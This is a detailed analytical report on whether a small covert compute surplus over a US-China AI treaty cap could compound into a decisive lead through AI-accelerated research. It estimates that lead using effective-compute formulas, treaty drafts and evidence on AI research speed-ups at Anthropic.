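# Whether a small compute advantage over an AI treaty limit can compound through automated AI research

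## The argument and the agreements it concerns

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power that each government's side may use to develop artificial intelligence. Suppose the United States and China agree to a cap, and one of them secretly uses 20% more computing power than it allows. Some people think even this small a breach could decide the contest between the two. The extra computing power might yield the first AI model good enough to speed up AI research, the faster research would yield a better model, and the lead would keep growing as the cycle repeated. Others expect the breach to matter very little, because developers with similar resources have stayed within months of one another, methods spread, and 20% more computing power yields a model only slightly better than the rival's.

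The answer matters to anyone drafting such an agreement because it affects how accurate inspections must be. Inspectors can tolerate errors of 20% if a breach of that size is harmless, but if it could be fatal, a single inspection that misses it could make the agreement fail.

### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

Developers make an AI model by training it with a program that repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model does well on its training data. Each such process is a training run, and its size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Compute means this processing work or, in reference to a stock of hardware, the chips that do it. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Nvidia's H100 chip can perform 989 trillion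 operations a second in a number format common in AI training.

More compute gives a better model, but so does algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that achieve the same capability with fewer operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a historical rate of about threefold a year, meaning that each year a given level of capability takes a third of the operations it took the year before. This rate is an average, and some progress comes in jumps. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of progress at the average rate.

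Effective compute puts both sources on one scale. It is the compute C multiplied by the efficiency A of the algorithms that use it. For a cheating party (1) and a compliant party (2), with the cheat 20% over the cap, the ratio between them is

effective compute₁ / effective compute₂ = (A₁ / A₂) × 1.2

As long as both sides use the same methods, A₁/A₂ equals 1 and the ratio stays at 1.2. The lead widens only if the cheat's algorithms improve faster than the other side's.

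Suppose the surplus makes the cheat's research 10% faster, so that it makes 13.2 months' worth of progress in a year while its rival makes 12. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the cheat ends the year with algorithms about 12% more efficient than its rival's, and its advantage in effective compute grows from 20% to 34%. The lead has widened but not compounded, because the difference in speed is still 10%. The lead would compound only if the better model raised that difference too, to 15%, then to 25%, and so on, and much of the disagreement is about whether it would.

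### What the agreements would limit

The most detailed public draft comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they chose to limit compute, which inspectors can measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) had used the size of training runs as a stand-in for risk for much the same reason. Scher and Thiergart also assumed that the likely violators would be well-resourced states, the case this report considers.

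The 2025 draft sets these limits:

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, when it is further training of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with advance notice, the approval of American and Chinese inspectors, and methods from an approved list |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without oversight |

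The upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art when the draft was written, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The draft also requires any cluster of more than 16 H100e to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen such chips cost about half a million dollars in 2025 and would take around a week to complete a run of 10²² FLOP, or about two years for one of 10²⁴.

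The agreement also bans some research, in addition to capping compute. The ban covers better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. Scher and colleagues say they dislike banning research but see no way to avoid it. If compute were capped but algorithms could still improve threefold a year, inspectors would have to track clusters a third the size of the previous year's, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous.

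For the compounding argument, the draft's weak point is that it restricts training new models far more than running existing ones. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to advance superintelligence by much. They warned that models able to automate AI development would require controls on use as well, which would be more invasive, and that such models could find efficiencies that make up for limits on hardware. That judgement is now out of date, and the warning has proved correct. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, dates a drastic acceleration of AI progress to roughly the summer of 2026. He attributes it mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Two powers that signed a treaty today would both enter it with models that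 already help with research.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published another design in July 2026. *AI 2040*, known as Plan A, recommends a course of events in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the governments take joint control of the chip supply, move nearly all chips into data centres that both sides audit, and let companies train better models under a capability ceiling that rises at the same rate for both. The group allows for a secret project on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors might miss, and calculates that such a project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage.

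That project has to work with a small fraction of the world's chips, cut off from the audited ones. A party that cheats with a compute margin of 1.2 has all the compute its cap permits plus another 20%, so an estimate for one case does not apply to the other.

No treaty of either kind is in force. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a notice from China's state news agency, Xinhua. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had also reached an understanding on human involvement in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The means of enforcing a cap are also missing. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing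 the Frontier* (2026), which states that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace AI progress deliberately and asks the US government to support an international effort to build them.

### The compounding argument

Spelled out, the case for fearing a small surplus has five premises:

1. The surplus gives the cheating party a better model than its rival can train under the cap.
2. That model speeds up AI research.
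3. The faster research produces a still better model, which speeds up research further.
4. The rival cannot copy the advances, or answer them in some other way, in time.
5. The gap that results is decisive: it lets the leader impose its will on the other side.

The argument depends on all of these conditions. For example, a lead that compounds can still disappear if the rival obtains a copy of the model.

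The argument also needs a reason why a *small* surplus would matter, which the list leaves out. The usual reason is a threshold. Perhaps a model trained at the cap can only assist human researchers, while a model trained with 20% more compute can run research projects by itself. A small difference in compute would then make a very large difference in research output. If usefulness instead rises smoothly with compute, the compliant party's slightly weaker model speeds up its own research almost as much, and the cheat gains little over it. Nobody can rule out a threshold, because the abilities of untrained models are so hard to predict. But it would have to fall in the narrow band between the cap and 1.2 times the cap, and a rival whose algorithms are still improving will pass through that band before long. A cheat who has crossed the threshold therefore has to make its gains quickly.

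The argument combines older ideas. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The second and third premises describe the same loop, but Good's version includes no rival and no limit on hardware.

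Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, added rival projects to the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete domination of the world, and asked when a single project might obtain one. His answer depends on how long the explosion lasts and how far the front-runner is ahead of the next project when it starts. If the explosion takes days or weeks, a lead of a few months is enough, because the first project finishes before the second begins. If it takes many years, several projects go through it at the same time. Defenders of the compounding argument therefore have to show that the loop runs fast compared with the head start that the extra compute gives.

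The argument has only recently been applied to competition over chips between two named powers. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that if American export controls kept China from acquiring millions of chips, the United States and its allies might for a time be the only ones with the most powerful models. He called it unclear whether this lead would last, but said it might become durable because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems. The essay concerns a very large difference in hardware and gives no support for applying the same reasoning to a margin of 20%.

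### The counterargument

Sceptics can grant that AI speeds up AI research, which would be odd to deny by late 2026, and still dispute the other premises. On the first, they accept that 20% more compute gives a better model but say that the improvement is slight, equivalent to a short period of ordinary progress. On the third, some expect the loop to fade because each further gain in efficiency takes more research than the last. They can add that a gap of a few months between two nuclear-armed states is hardly the kind of advantage Bostrom had in mind.

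The case against the argument, though, depends mostly on denying the fourth premise. Researchers change jobs, publish and talk. Followers imitate the leader's products, steal its secrets and train their own models on the outputs of its models. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues along these lines against Amodei's one-sided world. It says that export controls have slowed China's catching up but only postpone the day when it too has very powerful AI, and that DeepSeek showed how much skilled engineers could get out of a limited number of chips. If a country can stay competitive with far less hardware than its rival, a deficit of one-sixth looks bearable. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

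All of this evidence comes from a world without a treaty. Followers were working as fast as they could, and leaders sold access to their models and often published their methods. A party that breaches an agreement would publish nothing about the breach and sell nothing built on it, and its rival might have taken its best researchers off AI work. How small the gap between them would stay depends on what the compliant party is doing while the other cheats.

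### Three situations

In the first situation the compliant party does no capability research at all, as the MIRI draft requires. Its algorithms don't improve, so every month of secret work by the other side adds a month to the lead, even without a feedback loop. If the cheating party's algorithms improved at the historical rate of threefold a year, two years of undetected research would multiply its effective compute by nine, far more than the factor of 1.2 from the surplus. A small secret group would surely progress more slowly, since the historical rate came from a whole field working openly with more chips every year. Still, the main danger here is the forbidden research, and a party that kept exactly to the compute cap while breaking the research ban would also pull ahead.

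In the second case, the compliant party keeps improving its algorithms under the cap. An agreement might limit compute and leave research free, or let both sides advance together, as Plan A does. Both A₁ and A₂ then grow, and the lead widens only by the difference between their growth rates. The compounding argument applies most directly here, because the two sides differ only in the cheat's surplus compute and whatever its better model adds to that surplus. Diffusion narrows the gap, but it may run mostly toward the cheat, which can read whatever its rival publishes and keep its own results secret. The cheat should therefore never fall far behind in algorithms and may get ahead.

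In the third situation, the compliant party finds the breach and stops complying. If enough time is left, it can race or try to stop the other side by sanctions or harsher means. A party that kept up its algorithmic research has a team at work and methods close to the leader's, while a party that gave up research has to reassemble its team and then make up the whole distance. Both would still have chips, because the MIRI draft allows existing chips to keep running existing models. The injured party could therefore return to large-scale training quickly, but Scher and colleagues concede that keeping the chips also shortens the time a violator would need to build superintelligence in the open. If the parties had scrapped their chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders could end up weighing the risk that a covert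 project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

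## How many months of progress a compute surplus is worth

Feedback aside, a surplus is worth the time the compliant party needs to make up for it. Suppose the cheat trains a model today with m times the compute that the cap allows, where m is the compute margin. The rival can match that model once its own effective compute has grown by the factor m. If the rival's effective compute multiplies by g each year, it multiplies by g^t in t years, and the rival draws level when g^t = m. Taking logarithms and converting years into months gives

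months = 12 × ln(m) / ln(g)

For a margin of 1.2 and a rival whose effective compute triples each year, this comes to 12 × 0.182 / 1.099, or 2.0 months. Other cases work out as follows, in months:

| Yearly growth of the rival's effective compute (g) | m = 1.1 | m = 1.2 | m = 1.3 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (open race) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 (compute capped, algorithms still improving) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 |
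| 1.3 (compute capped, most research stopped) | 4.4 | 8.3 | 12 | 32 |

The more a treaty slows progress, the longer a given surplus takes to match. At g = 1.3, a 10% surplus gives a longer lead than doubling compute does in an open race. Inspectors therefore need to detect smaller surpluses when a treaty works better. If no undetected surplus were to be worth more than a month, inspectors could miss a surplus of up to 21% at g = 10, but only 10% at g = 3 and 2% at g = 1.3.

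With a margin of 1.2, the cheat has the same 20% advantage in effective compute in every row, so a longer lead does not mean a better model. The treaty only changes how long the advantage lasts. In the limiting case, g = 1, the rival makes no progress and never catches up while it complies. The research ban that Scher and colleagues propose aims at roughly this, but they expect that some algorithmic progress might happen anyway, and they want inspectors to watch medium-sized training runs partly to keep up with that progress.

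### How fast effective compute grows

In an open race, g is the growth in training compute multiplied by the growth in algorithmic efficiency. Training compute is easier to measure. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November, estimates that the training compute of the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Developers achieved this by using more chips, buying better ones and training for longer.

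Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. Lifland (2025), in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, settled on 6.3-fold after comparing about a dozen kinds of evidence. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guesses tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts recent total growth in effective compute at about tenfold a year and attributes half of the progress to compute and half to software.

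| Estimate | Compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | g | Months that m = 1.2 is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 3.2× | 3.2× | 10 | 1.0 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 5× | 2–6× | 10–30 | 0.6–1.0 |
| Lifland | 4.5× | 6.3× | 28 | 0.7 |
| Epoch AI | 5× | 10× | 50 | 0.6 |

These estimates of g differ by a factor of five, but because the formula uses the logarithm of g, they all imply that a 20% surplus is worth a month or less in an open race. Most of them predate the acceleration that Amodei places in the summer of 2026, and faster progress would make the surplus worth even less time.

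*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides a check that does not depend on an assumed rate of algorithmic progress. It uses 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. The best models gained 0.55 units a year on this scale, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Within families of models that share a training recipe, capability rose by about 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. Training with 20% more compute therefore adds 0.168 × ln(1.2), or 0.031 units, which the best models gained in about three weeks.

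The same scale predicts the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. An extra 0.031 units raises that length by about 12%, so a model that could manage one-hour tasks would manage 67-minute tasks. The figure of 0.168 is uncertain because it comes from only twelve models in three families, and the figures for individual families range from 0.12 to 0.20. Across that range, the surplus is worth between two and three and a half weeks of progress.

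### What a cap does to the rate

A fixed cap on training runs stops the growth in compute, so further progress must come from algorithms. Whether algorithms would keep improving at the old rate is disputed. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked up how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 innovations that went into two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments behind the transformer took only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. About half of the innovations would have been possible on eight H100 chips, and a quarter needed almost no compute because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The published figures understate the compute used because they leave out failed experiments, but researchers short of compute would also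 use it more carefully.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to expect a larger slowdown. An earlier study estimated that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small model one at a time, used estimates from other papers for those they had not tested, and could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. Most of the rest came from two changes that help more as training runs grow. The larger contribution came from replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer. In their experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Much of the estimated gain therefore came from applying a few ideas at ever larger scale, which a cap would prevent.

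The two findings are compatible, because Barnett counted innovations without measuring how much each one gained. Over eleven years, a 22,000-fold gain is about 2.5-fold a year, and a hundredfold gain is about 1.5-fold a year. If g under a cap were 1.5, a 20% surplus would be worth 5.4 months. This estimate is rough because the experiments used tiny models and the results had to be extrapolated a long way. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. If software improves tenfold a year and a cap doesn't slow it, the surplus is worth one month. Under a treaty that caps compute but permits research, the surplus is therefore worth about one to five months.

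A rival that could learn from the cheater would close the gap faster. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the MIRI draft's first author, Aaron Scher, estimates how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. It found a fall of 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025 and forecast about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. At 20-fold, the rival would make up a 20% surplus in about three weeks. But followers move this fast partly because they learn from the leader, and a secret project would prevent that. The slower rates are therefore the better guide.

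### Old capabilities for the rival, new ones for the cheat

By the time the rival matches the cheat's model, the cheat has a better one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that a given capability takes less compute, so developers with less compute can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of compute produces a better model, so every developer's models improve, and whoever has the most compute reaches each new capability first. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a plain-language summary by Heim and Pilz, gives an example in which a smaller company reaches dangerous capability X just as the largest investor reaches Y, which is more dangerous.

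Under a treaty, a constant surplus therefore gives a constant delay. At g = 3 and a margin of 1.2, the compliant party reaches every capability two months after the cheating party, both this year and in five years. The lead does not close on its own, and neither of the two effects makes it grow. Pilz and colleagues measure efficiency per dollar, so in their model cheaper chips also help the party that is behind. Cheaper chips would not help it under a cap on operations, where only better algorithms count.

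Real developers also use different algorithms, which the model ignores. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. When rivals differ that much in efficiency, a party with 20% more compute may still have the worse AI model. A ceiling on useful performance would also shrink the lead. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which the leaders had little to gain from more compute. AI research is unlikely to have a ceiling so close to what capped models can do, because models are still improving at it quickly.

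### Three ways to spend a surplus

The calculation so far is for a surplus used entirely on one larger training run. The cheating party could instead use it to run more experiments, or more copies of a model that does research. That would speed up research for as long as the surplus lasts, whereas a larger run improves the model once.

**A larger training run** has an immediate benefit, and it is the only one of these uses that directly gives the cheat a model its rival cannot train. It speeds up automated research only if the better model is also a noticeably better researcher. If the agreement limits chips rather than operations, the rival can easily match the run by training for longer. A run that takes the cheat 100 days would take the rival 120. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, so the rival can do this only while runs are well short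 of that.

**More experiments** let the cheat find better algorithms faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two AI powers and assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. On that assumption, 20% more compute makes research about 10% faster and adds 1.1 months to the lead each year. At g = 3, a larger run adds two months to the lead at once. The extra experiments would take 21 months to add as much, but they would keep adding to the lead after that.

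The gain also depends on how the cheating developer divides its compute. The leading developer in Gan's scenario puts half of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and the rest into serving customers. If it used 20% more compute in total and gave all of the extra to capability research, its research compute would rise by 40% and its pace of progress by 18%. A compliant rival could match that increase and stay within a cap on total compute by moving a little under half of the compute it uses to serve customers into capability research.

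**More copies of an AI researcher** add labour, which has its own diminishing returns. In Forethought's central case, doubling the number of researchers working in parallel raises the pace of software progress by only 23%, because they duplicate one another's work and share the same compute for experiments. Running 20% more copies would raise it by about 6%. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, that even millions of virtual researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results.

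The rival can also catch up in number of copies fairly quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model about threefold each year, so after two months the rival could run as many copies as the cheat runs today. Still, the number of copies affects the research loop most directly. Once models can do research unaided, every gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more copies, which can look for the next gain.

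### Whether a small margin can cross a threshold

Because capability grows smoothly with compute, a small surplus is unlikely to give the cheat the only model good enough to do research by itself, which is the usual fear. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the cheat's model can handle tasks only about 12% longer than its rival's can.

Research projects are long chains of steps, so a slightly more reliable model is more likely to finish them. Suppose a model has the same chance of failing in each hour of a project. If the capped model completes a certain project 10% of the time, a model that can handle tasks 12% longer completes it about 13% of the time. If the capped model succeeds 1% of the time, the better one succeeds 1.6% of the time. Both models can do the work, but the cheat needs fewer attempts, which is a real advantage, particularly when failed attempts use few resources.

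A sharp threshold would require success to depend on capability far more steeply than this. Ho and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to each benchmark and set the slope for WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, at 1. For 0.031 units of capability to raise a success rate from 10% to 90%, the slope would have to be about 140. Pilz and colleagues do cite cases in which a small increase in compute brought a large improvement, such as three-digit addition, and they note that the largest compute users would at first be the only ones with such a capability. But research draws on many skills, unlike a narrow task such as addition, so the ability to do it would appear suddenly only if those skills all arrived together or if one missing skill had been holding back the rest.

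If such a threshold exists and algorithms are frozen, the cheat gains the new ability only if the threshold falls in the narrow band just above the cap. The chance of that is about 8% if the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere, on a logarithmic scale, within the next tenfold increase in effective compute. If algorithms keep improving, the cheat crosses the threshold first, wherever it is, and is the only one with the new ability for the time given in the table, which is one month at g = 10, two at g = 3 and eight at g = 1.3.

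How much the cheat gains before its rival crosses the threshold depends on the research speed-up. Suppose both sides' compute is fixed, and crossing the threshold makes the cheat's algorithms improve s times as fast. By the time the rival crosses, the cheat's effective compute has gone from m times the rival's to m^s times. A margin of 1.2 becomes 1.44 if research doubles in speed and about 2.5 if it becomes five times as fast. Once the rival crosses, its research speeds up as well.

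Past abrupt gains came more from new methods than from slightly larger training runs. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were roughly ten times more efficient on some science and mathematics benchmarks, according to an estimate cited in an Epoch AI essay. Some methods do need scale before they help. Training GPT-2 to reason would plausibly have been useless, according to the same essay, but such training became important around the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Those models used thousands of times more training compute than GPT-2, and a 1.2-fold compute advantage covers very little of that gap. A cheat hoping for a jump would probably do better to use its surplus on experiments. If they produced one method as good as reasoning, and the rival did not find it, the cheat would have a tenfold advantage on the tasks the method helped with, compared with 20%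 from a larger training run.

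## How much a better model speeds up AI research

The second premise of the compounding argument is that the cheat's better model speeds up AI research. As of late 2026, there is good evidence that AI speeds up research, at least at Anthropic, which has published the most data. There is much less evidence about how much more the cheat's model helps research than its rival's slightly weaker one, and that difference is what matters for a small surplus.

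### Four quantities that people confuse

**The share of code that AI writes** is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing 80% of the company's code by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But writing code is only part of a researcher's job, and people with an AI assistant write programs they would never have bothered with before.

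**The share of research work that AI leads** is a newer statistic, introduced in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. More than 90% of the work reached at least the level of collaboration,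 and none was fully autonomous. The statistic doesn't measure speed, because Claude might lead a task without finishing it sooner than a person would, or save days on a task that a person still leads.

Most evidence on **the time that individuals save** comes from asking them. In a May survey by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The same people put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. Some of the time saved goes into supervising the AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

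**The speed-up of overall progress** is how much faster the best models improve than they would without AI's help. It is the closest measure to what the compounding argument depends on, and it is usually much smaller than the time savings people report.

### Why the whole speeds up less than its parts

The usual explanation is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest does not change, then

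speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI makes 80% of research ten times faster. Work that took 100 days would then take 28 days, with 8 for the accelerated part and 20 for the rest, so research would be 3.6 times faster overall. If AI did the 80% instantly, research would be 5 times faster. Claude led 26% of the work in August. If AI did that share instantly but gave no help with anything else, research would be 1.35 times faster.

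Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks. They actually do more of the tasks that have become faster, so they can gain more than the law predicts. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates how much more, using Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose that the contributors used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps with nothing else. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, they could at most have doubled the amount of code they merged. They merged eight times as much, so their mix of tasks must have changed.

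Kwa therefore uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another:

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

Kwa's central estimate is that AI multiplies output per researcher by 2.5. If researchers produce eight times as much code and do the same amount of other work, their output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Amdahl's law would give 1.8 for coding that is eight times faster. The 2.8 figure barely changes when Kwa varies how easily code can replace other work, but it depends more on how valuable the code is. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI mostly speeds up unimportant code, and to about 2 if AI also takes nearly twice as many lines to do the same thing.

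Research speeds up less than the researchers do, because they also need compute for experiments. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that raises the researchers' speed-up to the power 0.55, so researchers working 2.8 times as fast would speed up research 1.8 times. Models also improve because developers train them with more compute, which AI assistance does not directly increase. If compute accounts for half of progress, as Forethought estimated, the eightfold increase in code would translate to the best models improving only 1.4 times as fast.

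### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best direct evidence on overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

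The published part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, much like the scale that Ho and colleagues built. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR's staff included models from all developers, they got a ratio of 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks.

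Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with no other change in the rate, could explain the results from public models alone. Adding recent internal models made a continuing acceleration much more plausible and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anyone who watches only a rival's public products could therefore miss an acceleration, even if no treaty gives the rival a reason to hide it.

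METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and they guess that AI caused about 80% of it. If that guess is right, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, and AI raised that to 2 times. Other causes are possible. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which human researchers could have developed without AI's help. But reasoning models first appeared during METR's baseline period, so their arrival cannot easily explain a further acceleration after October 2025.

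Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. The company's own assessments are consistent with the figure. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

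Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI doubles the pace of overall progress, it must speed up research itself by more than that. Growth in training compute did not change, so algorithms must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If researchers' work and experimental compute matter equally, research speeds up by the square root of the researchers' own speed-up, so the researchers must be working 4 to 9 times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the researchers' speed-up today at perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

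Kwa's figure of 2.5 is far lower, but it dates from July and covers only help with code in the spring. Kwa also started from code and worked up to the pace of research, while Cotra started from progress and worked back to the researchers. Cotra's result is more sensitive to mistakes because squaring the measured pace of progress magnifies any error in it.

The research speed-up is the most useful of these numbers for a treaty, because a compute cap would leave algorithms as the main source of progress. If AI caused 80% of a doubling in overall progress, and algorithms had previously supplied half of progress, the research speed-up is about 2.6. Using the estimate of 1.4 for all developers' models instead of a doubling, it is about 1.6.

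If AI research sped up by a factor of 2.6 for both sides, a compliant party would also need about three weeks, rather than two months, to make up a 1.2-fold compute advantage.

### What a slightly better model adds

Training with 20% more compute than a rival gives a model about three weeks ahead on the scale that Ho and colleagues built. We can therefore estimate the gain for research by taking how much more useful successive models have become and scaling it down to three weeks.

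*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) is the most careful comparison of models as researchers. It uses eight open-ended tasks typical of frontier AI research to test whether a model can choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The model designs an experiment, a coding agent runs it and reports back, and the cycle repeats until the model has used 40 hours on an H100 chip or 120 hours have passed. Every model works with the same coding agent, so programming skill has little effect on the result.

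Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task. The score is a ratio of compute, so a model that reaches the expert's result with half the experimental compute scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, the highest of the 20 models tested. Its cost per attempt was about a thirtieth of the experts' average. The 95% confidence interval for the score is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight tasks. The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

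The same experiments look less dramatic when Sherburn measures the quality of the final results. By that measure, the best models' performance has kept doubling every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Both findings can be true because, when further experiments improve a result only slowly, even a slightly better result would have taken much more compute to reach. A small improvement in skill can therefore count as a large reduction in the compute needed.

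In Kwa's data, code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The same steps as before give research speed-ups of 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8. Anthropic also compared Claude with its own researchers on choosing the next step at difficult moments in real projects. According to The Next Web, Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later.

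| Measure | Observed change | What a model three weeks ahead would add |
|---|---|---|
| Research speed-up estimated from code (Kwa) | 1.3 to 1.8 in two quarters | 4% faster research |
| Efficiency with experimental compute (Sherburn) | Doubles every 3 months | 17% more efficient experiments |
| Quality of final results (Sherburn) | Doubles every 14.6 months | 3% better results |
| Choice of the next research step (The Next Web) | 51% to 64% in five months | 2 percentage points |
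| Self-reported value of work (METR) | 1.3 to 2 in a year | 2.5% more value |

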